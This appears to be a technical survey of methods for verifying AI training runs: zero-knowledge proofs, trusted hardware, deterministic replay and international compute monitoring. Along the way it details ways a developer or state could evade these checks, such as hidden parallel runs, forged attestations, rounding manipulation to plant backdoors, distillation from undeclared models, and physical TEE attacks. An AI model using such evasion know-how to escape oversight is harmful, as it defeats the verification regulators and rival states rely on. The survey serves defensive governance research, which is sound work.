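The last step in the example, confirming that the expressions equal 11 and 25, uses a polynomial commitment, which lets the prover show the value of a committed polynomial at one point without revealing the rest. The system of Liang and colleagues, which proves the loss of a finished model, works backwards through the model from a claim about the last layer's output. Sumcheck reduces that claim to one about the layer's weights, which is checked using the commitment, and another about the layer's input, which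 is the previous layer's output. The process repeats until it reaches the public test text. A proof of training has to do the same for the backward pass and the optimizer update.

So far the verifier has picked the random challenges, and an outsider might suspect that it colluded with the prover. The Fiat-Shamir transform removes the need for the verifier to pick them. The prover computes each challenge as a hash of everything it has sent so far, then publishes the proof as a file that anyone can check. A cheater can try many messages until the hash gives a challenge that lets a false proof pass, so designers have to make the chance of success per attempt so small that even an enormous number of attempts would be unlikely to succeed.

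Training steps are relatively easy to join because they all satisfy the same equations with different numbers. Folding uses a random multiplier to combine two such sets of numbers into one that satisfies a slightly loosened form of the equations. If either original set fails to satisfy its equations, the combined set almost certainly fails too. The prover folds in one step after another and proves only the final combination. For a training run, each fold would also have to check that the step begins with the weights on which the previous one ended. The equations can also enforce the condition on $W_0$ and the data order if they include the generator that derives both from a seed the developer did not choose.

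*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) reports results for Nova, a well-known folding scheme, applied to a small recurrent network that performs the same calculation at every time step. The proofs covered running the network, not training it. When the equations were written out in full, they exceeded practical memory limits beyond 32 steps. With folding, proving time grew with the number of steps, from 59 seconds for 64 steps to about 210 seconds for 256, while the proof's size (1.4 kilobytes) and the time to check it (7.9 milliseconds) stayed constant.

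### The floating-point problem

GPUs compute with floating-point numbers rather than in finite fields. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the GPU rounds after each operation. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1000, but adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. The result depends on the order of the additions, and a GPU splits long sums among many threads. According to *Sable*, results change with the GPU routine, the shape of the batch and the order of the sums, so floating-point inference is not an exact function of its inputs.

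*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. It distinguishes operations whose order varies from run to run from those whose order is fixed but differs between hardware or software setups. Its CPU emulator models every rounding step on the GPU and reproduces results bit for bit if the verifier knows the relevant details of the setup. This helps replay, at least for inference, but it helps proofs less, because a proof would need equations for every one of those rounding steps. Adding two floating-point numbers involves comparing exponents, shifting digits and rounding, whereas adding two field elements takes a single equation.

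Most systems therefore prove a fixed-point copy of the computation. They multiply each number by $2^s$, drop the fraction and work with the resulting integers. This has little effect on the accuracy of finished models. *ZKTorch* (2025) used 10 bits for every model it tested except one, which needed 12, and accuracy stayed at the level of the standard versions. Training requires longer integers because it consists of many small changes. With $s=10$, the smallest possible change to a weight is about 0.001, so an update of 0.0001 can be lost.

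*Sable* points out that a server has to run the same integer function that it proves. Similarly, for a proof of training to apply to the released model, the developer has to train in fixed-point arithmetic and release the resulting weights. If it trained in floating point and then proved a fixed-point rerun, small differences would build up over the steps, and the proof would end in different weights from those released.

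*A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows that proving each floating-point operation correct to within a small tolerance does not, in general, guarantee that the final output is close to correct. For any neural network, Zamir constructs another that computes the same function, but in which a cheater can steer the final output to any value within a bounded range by choosing errors in each layer that are no larger than the tolerance. The note covers only inference, but a training run has far more operations in sequence and the developer picks the architecture, so it would be rash to assume that training is any safer.

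*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computations in a random selection of a language model's layers. Its equations for normalization, an operation that rescales the values between layers, accept a range of answers, and the paper does not establish whether every answer in that range leads to the same text.

### Proofs that tolerate rounding

Two recent papers build the tolerance into the proof system and work out how much a cheating prover can exploit it. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, EUROCRYPT 2026) keeps the rounds of sumcheck but lets the verifier accept values that agree to within $\delta$. The prover and verifier both use ordinary approximate arithmetic, and the proof establishes that the claimed sum is within $\Delta$ of the true one.

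The tolerance gives a cheater a new strategy. In ordinary sumcheck a lie either disappears through one lucky challenge or survives. Here the prover can shrink it a little in every round until it falls below $\delta$. Counting the points where two polynomials agree no longer settles the matter, so Bitan and colleagues instead bound how often a polynomial that is large somewhere can be small at a random point. They get the best results with complex numbers, drawing the challenges from the unit circle. A cheater then succeeds with probability at most

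$$\frac{vd}{|S|} + 2^v \left(\frac{(v+1)\,\delta}{\Delta}\right)^{1/c_d}$$

where $S$ is the set of possible challenges and $c_d$ is roughly $2d$. The first term is the familiar one. The second is small only if the verifier's tolerance is far tighter than the accuracy it wants to establish.

Bitan and colleagues work this out for the inner product of two vectors with $2^{30}$ entries. Catching a false claim half the time requires $\Delta$ to be $2^{111}$ times as large as $\delta$, which means 111 extra bits of precision. Letting through fewer than one false claim in a billion requires 227 extra bits. They consider this practical because 111 bits fit into two additional machine words and the prover needs the high precision for relatively few operations. But a standard double-precision number has only 53 significant bits, and GPUs do most of their training arithmetic with far fewer.

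This result covers sums, but a neural network is a long sequence of sums and products. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extend it to layered circuits of additions and multiplications. The protocol moves from the output back to the input, much as Liang and colleagues' system does. Every gate has two inputs, so each layer produces two claims about the next, and the verifier merges them with a random multiplier from the unit circle. Das and colleagues set the tolerances in the opposite order, starting from the input, so that a large error in the output almost certainly remains detectable at every later check. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose answer is within $\Delta_0$ of the exact result and almost always rejects an answer that is more than $\Delta$ away, with no guarantee for answers in between.

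The gap between the two thresholds is a problem for training. The precision that Das and colleagues show to be sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth times the logarithm of its size. For 100 layers and a trillion gates, those two factors alone multiply to about 4,000 bits. Better analysis might reduce this, but a training run is thousands of passes deep. In their theorem, the exact result is also the one that arithmetic without rounding would give. An honest run on GPUs may well differ from that result by more than $\Delta_0$, and the verifier would then have no reason to accept it.

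Bitan and colleagues also leave two tasks to future work, implementing the protocol and finding polynomial commitments that stay sound under approximation. Das and colleagues give a zero-knowledge version, but its messages grow nearly in proportion to the secret input, which for a training run includes the dataset. Their circuits also have no gates for square roots or comparisons, which optimizers and common layers use, so these operations would need polynomial approximations. For now, a developer that wants a proof of training has to use exact arithmetic on integers.

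### What the verifier still has to trust

Even an exact proof requires trust in some things, including its mathematical assumptions. Some proof systems assume only that nobody can break a hash function. Others assume that certain elliptic curve problems are too hard to solve, but a large quantum computer could solve them.

Some zero-knowledge proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public values from a secret number and then destroys the number. Anyone who kept the secret number could forge proofs. Part of *ZK-HybridFL* depends on such public values, but its folding scheme does not. As a precaution, the secret is usually created in a ceremony where many people each contribute a share, so it stays unknown as long as at least one of them deletes theirs. Two rival governments could both take part, and each would then only have to trust itself to delete its share.

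A setup ceremony carried out honestly can still leave a proof system insecure if the procedure it follows is wrong. This happened with Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that secret transactions follow the rules. Its original setup procedure, which came from a peer-reviewed paper, published some values that it should have left out, and an attacker could have used them to create unlimited counterfeit coins. The flaw was present from the currency's launch in 2016. A cryptographer at the company developing Zcash found it in March 2018, an upgrade removed it that October, and the company disclosed it in February 2019. The company saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but counterfeits would not have been directly visible because the transactions were secret.

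The equations can be wrong as well. In 2019 the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, discovered that a hash function in their circuit computed its output without constraining it. A prover could fill in any value, just as with $q=50$ above, and withdraw other people's money. The developers exploited the bug themselves to move the deposits to safety. In 2025 the Solana Foundation disclosed a bug in the verifier's code of a program on its blockchain. The code omitted some values from the Fiat-Shamir hash, which would have let an attacker forge proofs and mint unlimited amounts of certain confidential tokens. The foundation knew of no exploitation.

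A forged proof of training would be just as hard to notice because, as Xue and colleagues point out, the verifier sees only the proof. Developers also have a reason to remove checks from their circuits, since every equation adds to the computation needed for proving, but removing them safely is tricky. Suppose a circuit that works modulo 97 requires $x+y=10$ and also that $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 10. Either range check follows from the other two conditions, so removing one is harmless. If both are removed, $x=50$ and $y=57$ would pass, because their sum, 107, equals 10 modulo 97.

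Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes a check only if it can derive the same fact from the remaining checks, and that rejects circular derivations. On circuits from ezkl and zkml with up to 25.3 million constraints, it removed a quarter of the constraints on average and cut proving time by a third. One of the earlier tools they compare, an analyser for the Halo2 proof system, flags values that a circuit assigns but never constrains, the type of mistake in Tornado Cash.

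These tools guarantee less than a verifier of training runs would want. Xue and colleagues' method ensures that the smaller circuit rejects everything the original rejects, but if the original lacks a check, the smaller one will too. The method also doesn't confirm that the equations match the declared training program.

A correct proof also does not establish when the computation took place, which machines ran it, or the minimum computing power the developer used. *Seal, Then Sample* cites work showing that a prover with secret weights can satisfy a model's equations without doing the advertised amount of computation, so the paper makes no claim about how much computation was done, even when it proves every layer.

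## The case for combining hardware, proofs and replay

Attestation fails if the developer extracts a signing key, a proof has to cover every step, and replay requires somebody else to handle the weights and data. The third position is to use each method for the part of the job it does efficiently and to check the result with another method.

The four designs below differ mainly in who or what does the checking: an inspector with a trusted cluster, an outside auditor, a protected program on the CPU, or a verifier who sees only proofs.

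### Snapshots on the chip, replay by an inspector

Shavit designed his scheme to reveal whether anyone has carried out a large training run that breaks agreed rules. It starts with firmware on every AI chip, which briefly freezes the chip at random moments (about once every ten days in his example) and hashes the part of its memory that holds weights. The firmware stores the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The developer keeps the copy of the weights. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

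A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot covers only a fragment of it. The hash of a fragment reveals nothing by itself, but it works as a fingerprint because two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same millions of numbers. For every logged hash, the developer must therefore supply a training transcript that leads to it. At first the developer hands over only hashes of the transcript. The verifier then chooses some segments, and the developer loads the real data and weights for them into a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, retrains the segments, compares the outcome with the logged fragment and reports only whether the developer passed.

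The developer could try to disable the logging, and Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. His answer is to send inspectors. They check a chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering, on the theory that most hardware attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide. Inspecting every chip is unnecessary, because one chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough. For a run that lasts a year, his formula for the number of inspections per year reduces to

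$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1-\frac{c}{C}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)\right)}$$

where $p$ is the desired chance of catching the run, $c$ the number of chips it uses, $C$ the number the developer owns, $f$ the number of snapshots per chip per day, and $T_m$ the number of days in which the verifier wants to catch it. A run of about $10^{25}$ operations would occupy 314 H100s for a year. If the developer owns 100,000 of them, a chip picked at random has a 0.3% chance of having taken part, and a 95% chance of having logged a snapshot within 30 days. The verifier then needs 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of success. For a run 13 times as large it needs only 60, so the largest runs are the easiest to catch.

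Replay is the weaker half of the scheme, because Shavit knew of no replay protocol proven secure against a developer who has the true transcript and can devote large resources to faking one. He left this as an open problem. Firmware also cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features.

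### An auditor who gets exactly the same weights

Shavit's cluster accepts small differences because GPUs round differently. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which describes a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, warns that an adversary can use such a tolerance to accumulate hidden shifts in the model. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the need for this tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. In their setting, a client pays a company to train a model, becomes suspicious, and asks an auditor to repeat the training.

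The trainer computes with more digits than the finished weights need and rounds after each layer. This removes most, but not all, differences between GPUs. Suppose values are rounded to two decimals, and the trainer's GPU gets 1.2351 while the auditor's gets 1.2349. The trainer rounds to 1.24 and the auditor to 1.23, and the two runs then diverge. To prevent this, the trainer logs that it rounded up, and the auditor uses the log to round up too.

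The auditor must not copy every rounding direction, though. If the trainer gets 1.2401 and rounds down to 1.24, an auditor who gets 1.2399 and also rounds down ends up at 1.23. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values near the midpoint between two rounded numbers, and logs a "round as usual" mark for the rest.

The trainer and the auditor each hash their weights at regular intervals and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the roots match, the auditor has confirmed the run. If the roots differ, they compare hashes further down the tree, halving the disputed stretch each time. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons locate the interval where the runs first diverge. A judge can rerun that interval alone to find out who is wrong, which also exposes a false accusation by a dishonest auditor.

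Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch. They also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, which they count at 117 million weights, on text by Shakespeare. Every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights. The log was about 20 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 and just under 100 for ResNet-50, but the auditor needed fewer than one in ten million of its entries. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Srivastava and colleagues list the slower arithmetic at higher precision as a further limitation.

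A trainer could manipulate the log by choosing rounding directions that lead to a model it prefers. With $n$ choices it can pick among $2^n$ models, which all come from the declared program and data and differ only because of rounding. Srivastava and colleagues think a trainer is unlikely to be able to plant a chosen backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) this way, but they leave a full analysis to future work. The larger drawbacks are that the auditor has to repeat the entire run and see the weights, and that the method did not yet cover training spread over many machines.

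Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at Gensyn, a company that builds a network for machine learning, report in *OPEN-1B* that they have since dealt with distributed training. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights, about 14 times as many as GPT-2 in the earlier test. Their software performs every sum in one fixed order on every supported chip, which makes it slower, and adds up gradients from different machines in a fixed order too. The order of the data depends on the seed and the list of files, not on the number of GPUs. Anyone can therefore replay a single step of the cluster's run on one NVIDIA GPU, Apple GPU or ordinary CPU and get the same bits. No volunteer could afford to replay the entire run, but many volunteers could cover it between them, and Gensyn published the data and intermediate checkpoints so that they can. A commercial developer would not publish these,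 but it could use the same software with a private auditor.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) leave the trainer's GPU code unchanged and imitate the GPU's arithmetic on a CPU. They ran chosen sums through NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, to find out in what order these add and where they round. The same sum of four products came to 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. They then wrote a CPU program that imitates each chip. In tests covering three GPU architectures, it reproduced products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices exactly every time. This method adds almost no work for the trainer, who keeps no rounding log, and the auditor only has to know which GPU the trainer used. But the program covers only matrix multiplication, and a CPU multiplies matrices far more slowly than a GPU, so it would suit a judge settling one disputed step better than an auditor repeating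 a run.

### A protected CPU program that checks a fast GPU

A TEE on the CPU can do the checking during training. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) first tried this in *Slalom* for running finished models. A protected program on an Intel CPU gave each matrix multiplication to an ordinary GPU, tested the answer with Freivalds' check, and did the remaining operations itself, which were about 1.5% of the computation in one image classifier. The system handled 6 to 20 times as many inputs per second as running the whole model on the protected CPU. For a 50-layer network, the chance of accepting a wrong result from the GPU was less than one in 22 billion.

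Tramèr and Boneh left extending Slalom to training as an open problem. Slalom converts all values to integers, which is harder in training because the weights change a lot in size. It also saves time by computing part of Freivalds' check in advance for fixed weights, but in training the weights change at every step, so that work can't be reused.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* avoids both problems by recomputing only some of the training steps, each in full. It checks whether a developer trained with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of any one person's record on the model. The training program caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. Since the noise makes the model less accurate, a developer has a motive to leave it out.

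The protected CPU program holds the official copy of the weights and all the random seeds. At each step, the GPU computes the capped gradients for a batch that the seed determines, and sends their average to the CPU program. The CPU program waits until it has received the average, then secretly draws a random number to decide whether to check the step. If it checks, it recomputes the gradient from the same weights and batch. Either way, it adds the noise, updates the weights and releases the noise seed so that the GPU can update its own copy. Training continues while checks run in the background, but the program issues a certificate only after every check has passed.

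If the program checks each step with probability $p$, it catches a developer who fakes $M$ steps with probability

$$1-(1-p)^M$$

At a checking rate of 10%, that is 99.5% for 50 faked steps, 65% for 10 and 10% for one.

The tests used one GPU with 64 protected AMD CPU cores and fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a language model of similar size. Checking 10% of the steps added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time, whereas training entirely on the protected CPU took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU. Because the CPU takes eight or nine times as long per step, checking one step in ten keeps it busy almost all the time. When 15% of the steps were checked, the CPU began to fall behind and the overhead rose to as much as 30%. Keeping up with tens of thousands of GPUs at this ratio would take a very large number of CPUs.

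The design deliberately tolerates a few faked steps, and checking 10% of steps misses a single faked one nine times out of ten. When the experimenters used 50 faked steps to steer a model towards one trained without noise, its score improved by less than one point on all but one task, and by 2.3 points on that one. This is reassuring about developers who want better accuracy, but much less so for other claims about training. Under the paper's worst-case bound, a developer who targets one person's record could multiply the privacy loss by hundreds, and Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few data points are enough to add a backdoor.

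### Commit during the run, prove a sample later

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the recomputation. This design is more of a sketch than the others, put together from Shavit's firmware and the proofs of single training steps in the previous section. It would go as follows:

1. Before training, the chip signs a hash of the settings and the ordered data, with a timestamp.
2. During training, attested software commits to the weights and optimizer state after every step, and collects the commitments in a Merkle tree.
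3. After training, the verifier receives the root of the tree and picks steps at random.
4. For each of these steps, the developer proves that it knows weights and a batch that match the commitments, and that the declared program turns the weights before the step into the weights after it.

The verifier sees neither weights nor data, so nobody has to build a trusted cluster. The developer proves perhaps a thousand steps out of a million, which takes about a thousandth of the work of proving the full run. Checking a thousand random steps would almost certainly expose a developer who faked 1% of the run, but would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a single faked step.

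The commitments would be useful even without attested hardware, because the sampled proofs would still catch false steps if the developer published the root directly. The hardware adds evidence that the weights were in a particular chip's memory at a particular time, so the developer can't invent a consistent chain of steps afterwards.

Two practical problems remain. Proving that gigabytes of weights match an ordinary hash takes a lot of computation, so the attested software would probably have to compute a commitment designed for zero-knowledge proofs. The run would also have to use integer arithmetic, as all current proofs of training require.

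### When a combination needs less trust

Using two methods doesn't automatically make the evidence stronger. It depends on how the second relates to the first.

Suppose, for illustration, that a determined developer has a 10% chance of being able to forge an attestation and, independently, a 2% chance of being able to forge a proof, for instance because of a bug in its equations. If the verifier requires both, and each covers the whole claim, the developer has to forge both, and the chance of that is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%. If the verifier accepts either one, the developer has to forge only one, and the chance is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8%. One forgery is also enough when the proof uses a value that only the chip attests to, such as a hash of the data, because a developer who breaks the chip can feed a false hash into even a flawless proof.

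Now suppose that 1 percentage point of each risk comes from a shared flaw, such as a mistake in the training code that appears in both the attested image and the proof's equations. The total risk is still 10% for the attestation and 2% for the proof, but the chance that both fail rises from 0.2% to 1.1%, because the shared flaw accounts for 1 percentage point. In the worst case, every flaw that breaks the proof also breaks the attestation, so the chance that both fail is 2% and requiring the attestation as well does not reduce the risk.

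| Arrangement | What the attacker must break | Chance if independent | Chance with a 1% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation alone | The attestation | 10% | 10% |
| Proof alone | The proof | 2% | 2% |
| Verifier requires both | Both | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Verifier accepts either | Either one | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| Proof relies on an attested value | Either one | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| Both systems handle the secret weights (reading the figures as chances of a leak) | Either one | 11.8% | 10.9% |

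The last row covers secrecy, which adding systems usually weakens. If two systems both handle the full weights, a leak from either one exposes them. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, one honest auditor among several is enough to expose a cheating trainer, so adding auditors makes cheating harder, but each auditor sees the weights and could leak them. Splitting a secret so that no single system holds all of it avoids this problem. The messaging service Signal has done this with enclaves from several vendors, as a later section describes.

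The rule for dependent methods applies to the protected CPU program. Tramèr and Boneh's guarantee to a remote client assumes that the TEE is secure, and recomputation by a compromised program provides no evidence. The combination still means that the verifier no longer has to trust the GPU.

In Shavit's scheme, whether a developer can cheat by defeating only one part depends on the claim being checked. A developer can hide a forbidden run by either disabling the logs without leaving traces or passing off a false transcript. If the claim is only that a declared run took place as described, replay on the trusted cluster still tests the transcript, even when the developer has forged the logs.

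Replay can therefore be a real second check on an attested run, but its value depends on how much of the run the developer faked. In the earlier example, a verifier reruns 10 of 100 segments. If only one segment is faked, the verifier misses it 90% of the time, so adding replay to an attestation with a 10% chance of failure only lowers the combined risk to 9%. If the developer has to fake 20 segments, the verifier misses all of them about 10% of the time, and the combined risk is about 1%.

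### Secrets, rounding and shared flaws

The most obvious objection to replay is that it exposes what the developer wants to hide. Srivastava and colleagues concede that their scheme works only if the trainer is willing to show the auditor the weights. Shavit's trusted cluster is one answer, but the developer must believe that it leaks nothing, and the verifier must believe that it computes correctly. Building a cluster that two rival governments both trust would be a substantial project of its own.

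*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that data protection rules may forbid a developer to hand over its training data, even to an honest verifier. In the paper's alternative, the verifier receives only checkpoints. It searches for artificial data that moves the weights from one checkpoint to a later one, trains new models on that data, and tests them on real examples. A forged record should produce poor artificial data. The method is for ownership disputes, where a thief has the model but not the record of its training. The verifier still sees the checkpoints, and the method doesn't establish which data the developer used. Sampled proofs would hide both weights and data, but would take more computation.

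Another objection is that recomputation requires determinism, which large training runs lack. Work on exact replay answers this fairly well, though each method works only under certain conditions. *ReplayAudit*, for example, gets identical bits with ordinary floating-point numbers, but its tests covered only matching hardware and software. It also tried integer arithmetic, which would have worked across different chips, but the integers overflowed.

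When exact agreement isn't possible, a verifier can still limit how much a developer gains from the tolerance. The program in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* adds up the discrepancies it finds on checked steps and stops the run when the total exceeds a limit. If a discrepancy is unusually large, the program repeats the calculation at higher precision to see whether rounding could explain it. The GPU can't predict which steps will be checked, so the limit also constrains deviation on the steps the program skips. In the GPT-2 tests, a run had at most a 5% chance of passing with more than 9.5 units of hidden deviation, where one unit is the largest gradient the protocol allows in a step.

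Chang and colleagues report that researchers have forged training records that pass checks by retraining, and that nobody had fixed this weakness. Deterministic training allows exact replay, which stops forgeries that rely on the small differences a check would otherwise allow, but not a developer who runs genuine training steps on batches designed to lead to a chosen model. To prevent this, Shavit suggests having firmware log a hash of the settings and batches before training starts. The developer then can't design the batches to reach a snapshot, because the snapshot doesn't exist yet. He saw no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist at the start because the model learns from attempts it makes during training.

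The objection about shared flaws is hardest to answer when the checks run on a single machine. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, one CPU draws the secret random numbers, holds the weights, recomputes the steps and signs the certificate, so a developer who breaks into it can fake everything. Using many protected machines doesn't help if the verifier needs every one of them to be secure. Srivastava and colleagues note that clients of a service that trains in TEEs lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts even one GPU's key.

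The checks should be independent of each other. A verifier can later replay segments of the training run on machines it bought itself from another manufacturer, using software that a different team wrote from the published description. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a client could have two competing training companies audit each other. Shavit's inspections don't rely on the chip's own report, because a person looks for physical damage.

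## Which adversary each approach can withstand

The number of independent checks a verifier needs depends on who might be lying to it. A cloud company and a government breaking a treaty could present the same signed report, but the government has far more to gain from forging it and is far better able to do so.

The makers of trusted hardware think about this in economic terms. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), the industry's aim is that attacking a protected program should not be "economically or logically viable" for whoever runs the machine. Someone who weighs a lie this way will tell it when

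$$G > k + qL$$

where $G$ is the gain from the lie, $k$ the cost of forging the evidence, $q$ the chance of exposure and $L$ the loss that exposure would bring. Suppose forging a GPU's reports costs $10,000 and the fake GPU then earns $1,000 a month. An anonymous seller with nothing to lose breaks even after ten months. A cloud provider that runs a 1% risk of losing a billion-dollar business can expect to lose $10 million. The Consortium concedes that nation states may weigh these things differently.

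### Four settings

**A customer checking a cloud provider.** The customer rents the provider's machines to train a model and worries that the provider, or more likely one of its administrators, will copy the weights or skip some of the work. An administrator has full control of the host software, but Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that cameras and locked cages help deter physical attacks. If the provider itself cheats, it saves some computing time or obtains one customer's secrets, but it could lose all its other customers if it is caught.

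**A buyer checking an anonymous seller.** Some networks pay anyone who connects a machine. The seller owns the hardware, may keep it at home, and can take as long as they like to attack it. They probably don't have much money, but a hobbyist could afford some of the attacks in the next section. A seller who lies gets paid for work they never did. The Hacker News (2025) describes how an attacker could read confidential transactions or collect rewards illegitimately on blockchain networks that rely on SGX, an older Intel TEE. A seller who is caught loses little if they can return under another name.

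**When a regulator checks a developer**, the developer owns the machines or rents them on a large scale, and it probably has more hardware engineers than the regulator. Under the European Union's AI Act, training a general-purpose model with more than $10^{25}$ operations brings extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer could understate its compute to avoid these duties, or hide data that it had no right to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that policies in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. However, the developer has to worry about fines, courts and employees who might talk.

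**When a state checks a rival state**, the rival controls the buildings and can pressure the people who work in them. Gloria Z adds that the rival may have had access to the data centre long before any inspector, and may have leverage over hardware vendors. By lying successfully, it could gain a lead over a country that kept the agreement. The cost of an attack hardly matters to the rival, and it can use an intelligence service to prepare one.

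The settings also differ in who supplies the program and data. The customer and the buyer supply their own, so they know what computation should have run and can rerun a segment of it without requesting confidential information. A regulator or a rival state has to get the program and data from the party it suspects.

### What the chip makers promise

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or its supply chain. Confidential computing is meant to stop a malicious administrator, and it gives some extra protection against other customers. ANSSI notes that vendors explicitly exclude physical and supply-chain attacks.

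The vendors' statements agree, though their marketing makes broader claims. In its slides on SEV-SNP, AMD recommends the technology for the public cloud and "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted". The physical protection listed there is against "offline" attacks such as cold boot, in which a thief reads memory chips after cutting the power. When researchers put an interposer between a running processor and its memory, AMD announced no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are "out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". In response to similar research, Intel stated that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical capabilities. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement about attacks on newer servers.

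NVIDIA promises slightly broader protection than the CPU vendors do. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. One of its stated goals is that interposers on the CPU-GPU link or on DDR memory cannot leak data. But the DDR memory belongs to the CPU, and the white paper leaves its protection to the CPU vendors, who exclude interposer attacks from what they protect against. Because the GPU's evidence depends on the CPU's, a verifier of training runs has to rely on the CPU vendors' narrower promise.

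All this is reasonable for a cloud customer, who can choose a provider with good physical security. ANSSI goes further and advises users not to rely on confidential computing at all if the provider may be hostile. It recommends switching to a trusted provider or using dedicated hardware in a controlled physical environment. This advice doesn't help a regulator, because the party under suspicion is the developer, who already has dedicated hardware in a controlled environment. Restricting access to the server room keeps out thieves, but it also lets the developer tamper with the chips unobserved.

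Physical possession of the chips doesn't help a developer defeat a proof or replay, but more resources do. A state could search a proof system for a bug and keep it secret, or spend more on producing a false transcript that passes replay.

### A run that nobody declares

Even perfect evidence about one run doesn't show what else the developer did. In a simple exploit that Gloria Z describes, a machine's owner starts one confidential virtual machine that runs approved software and correctly attests to it, then starts another that does something forbidden. Neither virtual machine can detect the other, so neither can report it.

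Secretly using a small share of a data centre's GPUs can be enough to reach a compute threshold. In her example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, and 1% of them work in secret. Those 100 GPUs would take $10^7$ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach $10^{24}$ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They would take more than three years to reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. A higher threshold therefore makes hidden runs easier to rule out, though 1% of a data centre ten times larger could reach the EU's threshold in about 116 days.

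*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into accounting for all the work done in known data centres and finding hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. Accounting starts with an inventory of chips by serial number. The verifier estimates how much work those chips could have done, then subtracts the work it has confirmed. If the chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and the verifier can confirm 97, up to three units may have gone into something else. The developer might overstate how much work a declared job took to cover the gap, so the verifier also has to recompute samples to check the developer's figures.

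Power meters and network taps provide a cross-check. A tap intercepts the data passing between chips, and the verifier compares this traffic with the declared work. Power is easier to measure but less specific, and a meter with a 1% error could miss all 100 GPUs in the example. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, using signals such as power and network use. Nobody has systematically tested them on operators who disguise their work.

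Detecting hidden data centres requires other evidence, such as infrared images of waste heat, reports from employees and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around both the chip-based and external devices until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

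### False data at the start

A developer could label a dataset "licensed books", fill part of it with private messages, and commit to it before training. Attestation, a proof and replay would all succeed, because the run did use that dataset.

An attested or proven search of the committed file can help, but it finds only what somebody thought to search for, so it may miss a paraphrased document.

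Synthetic data is harder to deal with. Ansari lists distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, among the ways to get around compute thresholds. A developer could secretly train a large model, use it to write the dataset for a smaller one, and declare only the smaller run. Every document might look harmless, and the declared compute would be correct for that run. The verifier would also need a record of where the text came from, including the training record of any model that wrote it. If the developer lies about that too, the verifier has to look for the undeclared run.

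An adversary could also design batches to fool replay, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such data and code among the open research challenges.

### Binding a run to a time and place

A developer might present a genuine record of a run that took place last year, or in another country. ANSSI warns that someone can capture a report from a genuine TEE and replay it elsewhere. The usual defence is a fresh challenge, such as the nonce that a GPU signs along with its report.

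A challenge sent at the end of training dates the report but not the months of work before it. To date the run itself, the verifier can make the training depend on the challenge:

1. The developer sends commitments $c_P$ to the program and $c_D$ to the data.
2. The verifier replies with a random number $r$.
3. Both sides compute the seed $s = h(c_P, c_D, r)$, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data.
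4. The developer sends a commitment to each checkpoint as soon as the run reaches it.

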